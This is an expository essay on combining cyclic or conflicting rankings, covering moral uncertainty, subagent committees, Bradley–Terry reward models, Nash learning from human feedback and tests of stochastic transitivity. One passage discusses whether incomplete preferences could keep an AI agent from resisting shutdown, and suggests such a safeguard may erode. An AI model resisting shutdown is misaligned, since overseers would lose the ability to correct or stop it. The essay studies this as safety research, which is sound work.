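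Some moral theories may not supply such numbers. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* gives the example of a Kantian theory that ranks lying below not lying but does not specify by how much. Even if every theory supplies numbers, they may be in different units. Multiplying all the freedom scores in the first set by ten does not change how that theory compares the programmes, but it raises C's average to 25.35, and C wins. The theories are comparable only if there is a non-arbitrary way to convert between their units.

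Arrow used only rankings for a similar reason. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to escape the impossibility result, because the method must also compare strengths between people.

The difficulty is smaller when the rankings come from different states of the world. The broker in the earlier example already has a common scale, because every portfolio's payoff can be measured in dollars. A designer can also make a machine's preferences transitive by choosing exchange rates between its aims, but still has to justify those rates.

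One way to set the rate is to rescale every theory so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 10, as in the table, but the rate then depends on which options are listed. Suppose a fourth programme scores −90 for freedom and 0 for each of the other aims. Rescaling would compress the freedom scores of A, B and C to 9.1, 9 and 10. With the second set of utilities, the averages would become 6.28 for A, 6.15 for B and 5.65 for C, so A would replace C as the winner.

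Verbal grades need less information. The official could grade each programme as excellent, good, acceptable or poor on each aim, and compare the programmes by their median grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, median grading can satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions that use grades in place of rankings. But the grades must mean roughly the same thing for each aim. If the standards for "good" can differ greatly between aims, the grades contain no more usable information than the rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

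### Rules that avoid comparing values

*Ordinal Theories and the Social Choice Analogy*, a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, recommends Borda's method when an agent cannot calculate an average. It rejects My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, which picks the option most likely to be best. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, argues that all three can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory the agent takes seriously. He makes the same objection to rescaling theories to give their scores equal variance.

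This can happen with Borda's method. Suppose an agent has three equally probable theories and considers three proposals, one at a time. Each proposal gains one unit according to two of the theories and loses five according to the third, and each theory opposes a different proposal. Because the agent has only two options each time, accept or reject, Borda's method follows the majority and accepts all three proposals. According to every theory, the total result is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3.

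We can tell that this result is bad without comparing the theories' units. An agent that averaged utilities at any fixed exchange rate would reject at least one proposal, because the three together have a negative average value at every rate. Even an arbitrary rate would prevent this kind of loss if the agent kept to it. The difficulty of comparing theories is a reason to doubt any particular average, but it does not make Borda's method safer.

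### Supermajorities and unanimity

An agent can also avoid the cycle by having fewer preferences, as with the supermajority rule described earlier. If it requires a probability above 2/3 in the 40/35/25 example, it still prefers B to C and so can rule out C, but it has no basis for choosing between A and B.

The agent can avoid losing money on undecided pairs by keeping what it has unless it prefers the alternative. If it treated those pairs as ties, it would swap B for A and then A for C without charge, and then pay to exchange C for B. It would have B again but less money, even though its strict preferences contain no cycle.

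A supermajority rule may also leave two options unranked even though a chain of preferences links them. With weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 on the same three rankings, a two-thirds threshold gives A over B and B over C, each with probability 0.70, but no preference between A and C. In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preference must be transitive but indifference need not be, and Arrow's other conditions still hold, there must be a group whose members each have a veto. When everyone in the group strictly prefers one option to another, the combined preference is the same, and it never reverses any member's strict preference.

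Requiring unanimity lets any single ranking veto a preference. In the 40/35/25 example, no pairwise probability is higher than 0.75, so the agent has no preference between any two of the three options. It would still prefer having A to having A and paying a fee, because every ranking does.

### Wentworth's committees

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that an agent can behave sensibly without ranking every pair of options. He imagines an agent that prefers pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. If it has a pizza with one of the toppings, it will not swap it for a pizza with the other. No utility function describes this, because an agent with equal utilities for the two would accept a small payment to swap.

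A committee of two could behave this way. One member cares only about having pepperoni, the other cares only about having mushrooms, and each can veto any change. Both accept a move from cheese to either topping, but a swap from one topping to the other is always vetoed by the member who would lose their favorite.

A unanimous committee cannot pay to go through a cycle of trades. If it ended up with the option it started with, every member would be back at the same utility. Since no member had accepted a loss at any step, none could have gained either, so no step was worth paying for. A majority committee can cycle because it can outvote a different member at each step. In the 40/35/25 example, a unanimous committee would keep whichever option it had at the start.

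Wentworth also argues the converse, that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension, which is two for the pizza example. He concludes that if we know only that a system does not waste resources, we can model it as a committee of utility maximisers without assuming that it is a single one. His main example is a financial market, where traders can refuse any deal that makes them worse off. The market's later choices depend on how earlier trades distributed wealth, so it may have no utility function of its own. His argument does not cover choices under uncertainty.

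### Contracts between the members

Wentworth later withdrew part of this argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with a colleague, argues that a committee with vetoes can miss improvements that every member wants. In their example, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John will veto the change to anchovy and David will veto the change from anchovy to pepperoni.

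Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will then be offered one trade, either from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they end up with mushroom or anchovy, each half the time. If they agree beforehand not to use them, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time. The chance of anchovy is the same either way, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so both expect to be better off. If the two starting points are not equally likely, they can let chance decide whether each veto applies, and choose the odds so that the chance of anchovy stays the same.

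The same opportunity exists whenever the committee prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. The three options in the 40/35/25 example do not meet this condition under unanimity, because the committee has no preference between any two of them. But suppose programme A has a second version with a slightly larger budget, which every ranking places just above A. The committee prefers the larger version to A but has no preference between either version and B, so its members may gain from a contract.

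Wentworth and his co-author conclude that members who can make such contracts will tend to complete their preferences until the committee acts like a single utility maximiser. Each member only has to judge whether the contract is better by its own measure, so the members do not need a common unit of value. They must still agree on how to share the gains, and bargaining may fail.

The argument matters for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI agents that do not resist shutdown. A safeguard that relies on gaps in an agent's preferences may not last if the agent has an incentive to fill them. *Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument as intuitive rather than as a rigorous proof. It assumes that the members have the same beliefs about future offers, and that they plan ahead when they make the contract but not when they trade. The planning might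 instead come from a designer or a training process, which could fill the gaps before the agent makes any choices.

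## Training a model on people whose rankings form a cycle

Developers of language models also have to merge rankings, but theirs come from the people who supply feedback. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. The language model writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Annotators do this for many prompts.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a single score that predicts the annotators' choices.
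3. They train the language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Suppose A, B and C are responses to the same prompt, and every annotator ranks them consistently. P(A≻B) is now the share of annotators who prefer A to B. A different annotator may judge each pair, so the pooled data look like the choices of a fresh-draw chooser, which draws a new ranking for each comparison.

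Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(A) is the score of response A:

P(A≻B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Like a utility function, the scores cannot represent a cycle. The formula also restricts the sizes of the majorities. The odds of A over B are e^(r(A) − r(B)), so the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A always multiply to 1. In the 40/35/25 example, the odds are 65:35, 75:25 and 60:40, which multiply to about 8.4.

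### Fitting scores to a cycle

Developers choose the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. If A wins more often in the data than the scores predict, raising r(A) slightly improves the fit. If A wins less often, lowering r(A) does. At the best fit, therefore, each response's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. For A, this means that

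predicted P(A≻B) + predicted P(A≻C) = actual P(A≻B) + actual P(A≻C),

and the same holds for B and C.

In the equal-weights example, each response beats one rival with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, for a total of 1. Equal scores fit best because they make both probabilities 1/2, which also total 1. The reward model therefore gives the same output as if the annotators had tossed coins, and training on its scores does not push the language model towards any of the three responses.

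In the 40/35/25 example, the actual win totals are 1.05 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.85 for C, which are the Borda scores from the previous section. The model predicts more wins for a response with a higher score, and its predicted totals equal the actual ones, so the model's scores must follow the Borda order. Solving the equations gives scores of about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C.

| Preference | Actual share | Predicted share |
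|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

Each prediction is about 17 percentage points too low. The errors are equal because each option's predicted total of wins has to match its actual total. If the model underestimates how often A beats B, it must overestimate how often A beats C by the same amount, and the same constraint applies to B and C. The resulting order, B≻A≻C, contradicts two of the three majorities, whereas A≻B≻C would contradict only one.

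The third step trains the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant τ times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values. The solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. If A, B and C are equally likely initially and τ is 0.1, the trained model writes B 65% of the time, A 33% and C 2%. If τ is 0.01, it writes B more than 99% of the time, although 65% of annotators prefer A to B.

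### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

Annotators rarely compare all pairs equally often. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the actual ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A small imbalance can therefore change the winner. In the 40/35/25 example, A and B have equal scores if annotators compare A with B one sixth more often than they compare the other pairs. If they compare A with B even more often, A comes first.

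In practice, the language model being trained generates the responses that people compare, so the mix of responses changes during training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers then have to retrain the reward model, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right if the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt are independent draws from two separate sources. Developers can arrange this by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. The resulting data contain no cycle, but only because the developers decided in advance which source was better.

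### Who is giving the feedback

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the link between Bradley–Terry fitting and Borda's method in *Distributional Preference Learning*, before the current work on cycles. Their proof covers data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion she is using or the day of the week.

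Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on the users' choices leads the chatbot to leave the grant out, although the information would help the poorer students far more than it would bother the others. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average utilities from such comparisons, because they do not show how much each choice matters. They also note that annotators may have the same reason to misreport their preferences as voters under Borda's method.

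Researchers tested the effect of hidden context on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then had them score pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs. The model trained on harmlessness did so in only 3.7%, but its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 49.5%, about the same as chance. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs and judged helpfulness with 68.2% accuracy.

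Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models to give each response a range of possible scores, and judged responses by the low end of the range. The best version reduced harmful choices to 13.4%, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%. The ranges make disagreement visible but do little to represent cycles, because the models treat the scores of two responses as independent. One version uses normal distributions, so the response with the higher average always has a majority and no cycle is possible. The other allows scores to follow any distribution over a fixed set of values. It can represent a cycle of three, but not one in which all three majorities exceed 61.8%, the limit for independent scores.

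Chawla and colleagues apply a similar idea to a language model's own choices. They look for several consistent orderings in data that seem incoherent when pooled.

### When a reward model can match the majority

A developer might stop trying to predict the exact percentages and require only that, of any two responses, the one most annotators prefer gets the higher score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) proves that, if no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. This follows from the earlier points about utility functions. No utility function can represent a cycle, but majority preferences without ties or cycles form a ranking, which a utility function can represent.

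This result applies to any scoring rule, not just Bradley–Terry. But even when suitable scores exist, Bradley–Terry fitting may not find them. Liu and colleagues give an example with five annotators, two of whom rank A≻B≻C and three C≻A≻B, so there is no cycle and a majority puts C first. However, A's win rates are 100% against B and 40% against C, which add up to 1.4, while C's are 60% against each rival, which add up to 1.2. A therefore gets the highest score, and a language model trained for long enough will always write A.

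A cycle guarantees only that the scores will put at least one pair of responses in the wrong order. Among a hundred responses, that pair could be two poor ones that the language model would hardly ever write. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the size of the distortion would be useful, and suggest that it may depend on the number and structure of the cycles.

### Why cycles multiply with the number of responses

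Liu and colleagues also argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. They assume that annotators' rankings follow the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks her first choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks her second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, she ranks A first with probability 3/6 and then B with probability 2/3, so A≻B≻C has probability 1/3. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

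Suppose a fixed panel of at least three annotators ranks n responses, and the weights all lie between two fixed positive limits. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of having no cycle then falls at least exponentially as n grows.

The case of three equally weighted annotators shows why. Any given three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18, as calculated earlier for three voters. If n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the order within each group is independent of the order in the others, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). This is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300. The actual chance of no cycle is even lower, since responses from different groups can also form cycles.

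These cycles arise by chance because the panel is small, like those in the samples of voters described earlier. In an unlimited population that follows the Luce model, the share of people who prefer A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of A's and B's weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight, so the population's majorities contain no cycle. If developers want the language model to suit the wider population, the reward model should smooth out the panel's accidental cycles.

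The Luce model also rules out the kind of disagreement in the equal-weights example, where three groups hold different rankings and surveying more people would not remove the cycle. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect lasting cycles among real annotators, who may fall into groups with different values or may agree on most things.

Liu and colleagues also note that, in practice, annotators typically rank only a few responses. When the researchers simulated random distributions over rankings of three responses, about 6% produced a cycle, consistent with the 1/16 derived earlier.

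### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses as input and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. It can represent a cycle because it does not have to score each response separately. With unlimited data, its estimate for a pair would not depend on how often annotators had compared that pair.

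Training then becomes a game between two language models. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model could do better by changing its behaviour.

For three fixed responses, this game produces the maximal lottery. In the 40/35/25 example, the model would therefore write B only 20% of the time, whereas reward training with a very small penalty would make it write B almost every time.

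Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score, because two models that keep adapting to each other can cycle through strategies without settling, as players of rock, paper, scissors might. Munos and colleagues avoid this by training the model against a blend of its current and original versions, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original. They prove that the current model converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game if the algorithm can adjust the probability of each response separately. This is not possible with large language models, so in practice the method is an approximation.

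Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text, with another language model, Google's PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best version won 60% of its comparisons with a model trained on rewards. The result depended heavily on how much weight the blend gave to the original model, and a version that gave it more weight won only 28%. The researchers say the experiment is not meant to show which approach is better, partly because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

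In later work, *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) replaces the game's simultaneous play with refinement, in which the language model starts from one response and looks for another that people would prefer. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the Nash approach to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

### When the equilibrium is a mixture

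Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium is a mixture exactly when no response beats every other by a majority. A cycle alone does not guarantee a mixture, because a response outside the cycle may beat every response in it.

They also show that, for a fixed panel that follows the Luce model, such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But in the unlimited population, the response with the largest weight beats all the others. If no other response shares that weight, reward training and Nash learning without a penalty both lead to that response. The theorem therefore supports mixtures only to the extent that the language model should satisfy that particular panel, including the chance variation in its rankings.

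Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture also reflects diverse preferences better and is more stable. They imagine three groups of people whose majority preferences among three responses form a cycle. If the first group has 31.3% of the people and the others have 34.3% each, reward training makes the model always write the first response. If the first group grows to 35.3% and the others shrink to 32.3% each, the model always writes the second. In both cases, the Nash equilibrium gives each response a probability between 31% and 36%.

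A mixture respects minority preferences only to a limited extent. It gives each user a response chosen at random, which may not be the one she prefers. If 51% of annotators rank A first, the model always gives A, and the preferences of the other 49% have no effect. Even when there is no overall winner, a response can have zero probability. Liu and colleagues give an example of four responses in a single cycle, where the equilibrium gives three of them a probability of 1/3 each and the fourth a probability of zero.

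### Models that can represent a cycle

A model that compares responses in pairs needs 45 comparisons to cover ten responses, and its answer can change when the two responses in a pair swap places. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a "general preference model" that avoids both problems by reading each response once and turning it into a list of numbers.

The simplest version gives each response two numbers, which we can picture as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper. A beats B if B's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. The logarithm of the odds that A is preferred to B is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. Three arrows spaced a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle, and if each has a length of about 0.89, every majority is 2/3, as in the equal-weights example.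 The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the tips of all the arrows lie on a straight line that misses the centre, so the arrows span less than half a turn and cannot form a cycle.

With enough numbers per response, this method can represent any pattern of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues report that it predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly in their tests, while Bradley–Terry models did about as well as random guessing.

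Two numbers per response cannot represent a cycle together with a response D that beats all its members. The arrows of the cycle surround the centre, so they cannot all lie within half a turn of D's arrow in one direction, as they must for D to beat them all. More numbers allow some such patterns, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed quantity of numbers, there is a cycle that cannot be represented together with a response that beats all its members. The paper proposes a hybrid that gives each response an ordinary score as well as an arrow, so D can beat the whole cycle by having a high score.

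The hybrid rests on a theorem that any set of pairwise preferences, measured in log-odds, splits into differences between scores and a purely cyclic part. In the 40/35/25 example, the log-odds are 0.62 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. With the three responses weighted equally, the scores are 0.07 for A, 0.16 for B and −0.23 for C, and the cyclic part adds 0.71 to each of these log-odds. For A over B, the sum is 0.07 − 0.16 + 0.71 = 0.62. The scores follow the Borda order here too, but the hybrid keeps the cyclic part that Bradley–Terry fitting discards.

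Huang and colleagues tested the models on artificial preferences in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. The models first learned which response was best, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage faster than a general preference model with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. A general preference model with two numbers failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

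The gains on ordinary data were small. On RewardBench 2, a test that mostly involves picking the best of four responses, the hybrid scored 57.6% with a small language model as its base, the best general preference model scored 56.4%, and Bradley–Terry scored 55.9%. With a larger language model, the hybrid scored 71.0% and both alternatives scored 70.1%. Removing parts of the design sometimes improved the results, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from separating scores from cycles. The separation was also imperfect, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows may have captured some of the ordinary ranking.

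They also used the hybrid to train a language model, initially giving the scores more weight and gradually increasing the weight of the cyclic part. When the smaller preference models provided the feedback, the trained model had a win rate of 46.8% on a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for a model trained with a standard version of the same kind of training using Bradley–Terry scores. A language model again judged the responses. Better performance on these prompts doesn't show that people's preferences are cyclic.

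### Cycles among real annotators

The case for these methods depends partly on how often annotators' majority preferences form cycles. A limited search found no published measurement of this. The real-world cycle that Liu and colleagues cite comes from a large electorate, and Huang and colleagues had to construct the cycles in their experiment.

Many datasets cannot reveal a cycle even if one exists. The Anthropic data that Siththaranjan and colleagues used contain only two responses for each conversation, and a cycle needs at least three. Annotators may share a view of what makes a response good, much as voters share a left–right scale, or they may weigh accuracy, brevity and tone in ways that conflict.

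Researchers could test for cycles by asking the same people to compare all three pairs from each set of three responses. They would need many people for each set, because a small panel can produce a cycle by chance.

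## How to test whether cyclic choices come from several rankings

Suppose an agent chooses many times between each pair of three options, and more often than not it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. This pattern has three possible explanations. The agent may have one ranking and make mistakes. It may have several rankings and draw one each time it chooses. Or its preference may be cyclic, so it would make the same three choices every time if it never made a mistake.

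*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer whose preferences form a cycle even though he neither draws a ranking at random nor takes a vote among several rankings. He cares most about intelligence, but test scores are unreliable, so he chooses the higher-scoring of two applicants only if their scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise chooses the more experienced one. Suppose A scores 120 and has six years of experience, B scores 123 and has four, and C scores 126 and has two. He prefers A to B and B to C for their experience, but C to A for intelligence.

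Like this employer, a majority chooser always makes the same choice from a given pair, so the tests below can't detect it. They can detect an agent that chooses by drawing one of its rankings at random.

### Three conditions on pairwise probabilities

Let P(A≻B) be the probability that the agent chooses A over B. Three conditions on these probabilities each correspond to a different kind of agent.

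- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A≻B) and P(B≻C) are at least one half, so is P(A≻C). An agent with one ranking satisfies it if its chance of a mistake is below one half on every pair.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires, in the same circumstances, that P(A≻C) is at least as large as the larger of the other two. Independent-noise models such as Bradley–Terry satisfy it. If A has the highest score and C the lowest, A's lead over C is at least as large as A's lead over B or B's lead over C, and a larger lead means a higher probability.
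- The triangle inequality requires that P(A≻B) + P(B≻C) + P(C≻A) is at most 2. Every distribution over rankings satisfies it, as shown earlier.

| Example | P(A≻B) | P(B≻C) | P(A≻C) | Strong | Weak | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scores one point apart | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | holds | holds | 1.58 |
| Three rankings at 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | fails | holds | 2.00 |
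| Equal-weights example | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | fails | fails | 2.00 |
| Certain on two pairs, undecided on the third | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | fails | holds | 2.50 |

The equal-weights example fails weak stochastic transitivity, but its choices could come from several rankings. The last row satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but no mix of rankings can produce it. If the agent always chooses A over B and B over C, every ranking it draws places A above C, so it could never choose C over A. An agent with one ranking could still produce the numbers in that row if it found A and C hard to compare and guessed between them.

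*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) uses a story about two dissertation advisers to show how misleading intuition can be here. Jim's adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time each, as in the equal-weights example. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, which changes from day to day, though her choices seem irrational. Bob's adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library and the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time each, but the coffee shop over the alumni centre only 30% of the time. These probabilities sum to 2.1, above the maximum of 2, so he cannot always be choosing the nearer place, wherever he teaches, even though he seems more sensible than Jim's adviser.

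An agent might both draw from several rankings and make mistakes. Suppose its chance of a mistake on each pair is fixed, below one half, and the same whichever option it currently prefers. Mistakes then move every observed probability towards one half. If all three steps of a cycle have observed probabilities above one half, the probabilities without mistakes must be at least as high, and they still cannot sum to more than 2. So if the observed probabilities sum to more than 2, drawn rankings and mistakes of this kind cannot explain the cycle, either separately or together. This assumes that the pair on offer does not influence which ranking the agent draws.

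### Two meanings of "random utility"

Random utility models do not always obey strong stochastic transitivity, though writers on choice sometimes state that they do. Models with independent noise do obey it, and many people have these in mind when they use the term "random utility model".

In a random utility model, in the general sense, the agent draws a utility for every option from some joint distribution and chooses the option with the higher utility. If ties have zero probability, each draw ranks the options, so the model is a distribution over rankings. Conversely, any distribution over rankings of three options is a random utility model, because each ranking can be written as utilities of 3, 2 and 1 from best to worst. Doignon and Rexhep (2015), in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*, trace this equivalence to Block and Marschak's work of 1960. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in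 *Do large language models rank moral values?*, call the model the "general random utility model" to avoid confusion.

What a model guarantees depends on how the utilities vary:

| Model | Strong | Weak | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores with independent, identical noise | yes | yes | yes |
| Normally distributed utilities, possibly correlated | no | yes | yes |
| Any distribution over rankings | no | no | yes |
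| One ranking with a separate error rate for each pair | no | yes | no |

Normally distributed utilities cannot produce majority cycles, even when they are correlated. Strong stochastic transitivity can still fail, because high variability in an option's utility moves its choice probabilities closer to 50%. Rejecting the Bradley–Terry model is therefore not evidence against random utility in general, and neither is a majority cycle.

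### The linear ordering polytope

The three probabilities P(A≻B), P(B≻C) and P(C≻A) mark a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Each corner represents an agent that always gives the same three answers. Six corners are the six rankings, and the other two, where the probabilities are all 1 or all 0, are the two cycles.

If an agent draws from several rankings, its choice probabilities are a weighted average of the six ranking corners. These averages form the linear ordering polytope, which is the cube with its two cyclic corners cut off along the planes where the coordinates sum to 2 and to 1. The polytope fills two thirds of the cube, whereas weak stochastic transitivity allows three quarters. Having several rankings is therefore the more restrictive hypothesis overall, even though it permits a sixth of the points that form a majority cycle.

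The same construction works for more options, with one dimension for each pair. For up to five options, the probabilities fit some distribution over rankings exactly when every set of three satisfies the triangle inequality in both directions. Doignon and Rexhep list 40 faces for the polytope of five options. Twenty are triangle inequalities, and the other twenty keep the ten probabilities between 0 and 1. The polytope for six options has 910 faces, and only 70 are of these two kinds.

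Choices can satisfy every triangle inequality even when no probability distribution over rankings produces them. For example, an agent might face six options in three pairs: A and A′, B and B′, C and C′. It always prefers A′ to B and C, B′ to A and C, and C′ to A and B. Between any other two options, it chooses each with probability 1/2. These choices satisfy every triangle inequality. But no ranking that fits the fixed preferences can place both A above A′ and B above B′, because that would complete the cycle A≻A′≻B≻B′≻A. The same goes for the other pairs, so at most one of A≻A′, B≻B′ and C≻C′ can hold in any such ranking. If the choices came from a distribution over rankings, the probabilities of these three preferences could therefore sum to at most 1, but each is 1/2, so they sum to 1.5.

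The number of faces rises to 87,472 for seven options and to at least 488,602,996 for eight. In *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) knew of no complete list for eight options, but they avoided needing one by representing rankings as paths through a network. If each step of a path adds the next option in the ranking, a network for eight options has 1,024 possible steps and needs only one inequality per step, plus some equations.

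### What pairwise probabilities cannot show

An agent can satisfy all these inequalities without having any rankings. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time, and has the opposite preferences one third of the time. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 each, as in the equal-weights example, but its preferences are cyclic on every occasion.

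In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) gives an example in which even the majority preferences look consistent. One third of a group holds the cycle, one third holds the opposite cycle, and one third holds the ranking A≻B≻C. The group chooses A over B, B over C and A over C two thirds of the time each. These figures satisfy all three conditions, although two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences.

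Pairwise probabilities do not always identify which rankings an agent holds. An agent that chooses each option in every pair half the time might hold all six rankings of A, B and C with equal probability, or only A≻B≻C and its reverse, each with probability one half. The tests can show that no distribution over rankings fits the agent's choices, but they cannot confirm that the agent has one.

### Data that can separate the explanations

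One remedy is to record which answers the agent gives together. The table compares two agents from earlier, one with three equally likely rankings and one that holds the cycle two thirds of the time and its reverse one third of the time. It shows how often each gives three answers that form a cycle.

| When the agent draws a new preference | Three rankings | Cycle and its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Once per session | never | always |
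| Before every comparison | 1/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time |

Linked answers completely distinguish the two agents if each keeps its preference for a whole session. They don't help if the agents draw a new preference before every comparison, because both agents then give three independent answers with the same probabilities.

Offering all three options at once can help test whether an agent draws a ranking at random for each choice. Butler and Pogrebna's limit implies that such an agent cannot choose A from the three more often than it chooses A over B or A over C. If it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 each, it can choose no option from the three more than 1/3 of the time, so it must choose each exactly 1/3 of the time. Any other result rules out random rankings, provided that seeing the third option does not change how the agent compares the other two. Equal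 shares would not confirm random rankings, because an agent with a cyclic preference has no best option and might also choose at random.

Researchers can also ask the same person the same questions twice. Suppose people make mistakes 20% of the time on every pair. Someone with a cyclic preference shows the same cycle twice if she makes no mistakes in six answers, which has probability 0.8⁶, or 26%. Someone with the ranking A≻B≻C shows the cycle twice if she mistakenly chooses C over A both times and makes no other mistakes, which has probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2², or 1.6%. A fresh-draw chooser that makes no mistakes shows a given cycle twice with probability at most (8/27)², or about 9%.

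Birnbaum's "true and error" model builds on this idea by estimating a separate error rate for each pair and the share of people with each of the eight possible sets of preferences, including the two cycles. The model allows people to differ from one another but assumes that each person's preferences are the same both times.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment on cyclic choices tested whether people would use a rule like the employer's. Tversky made five gambles, from *a*, with a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, to *e*, with an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble had a slightly better chance and a slightly lower prize than the one before it. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so that small differences would be easy to ignore. He expected people to choose the higher prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart.

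Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each chose 20 times between every pair over five weekly sessions. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by his test. One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but *e* over *a* 85%. When interviewed, another described the expected rule almost exactly but did not think it would lead to intransitive choices.

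In a second experiment, Tversky selected 15 of 36 students to choose between imaginary college applicants, and he tailored the applicants to the differences in ability that each student tended to ignore. The students' choices were intransitive in 30.7% of the sets of three applicants. The best-fitting probabilities predicted 19.9% when they had to obey weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2% when they had to fit the employer's rule. Because Tversky selected both the people and the options, his results are evidence about whether systematic cycles can occur, not about how common they are.

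Tversky also used a standard statistical test that gives the wrong significance levels when the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of what a hypothesis allows. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one of the violations in the gambling experiment remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

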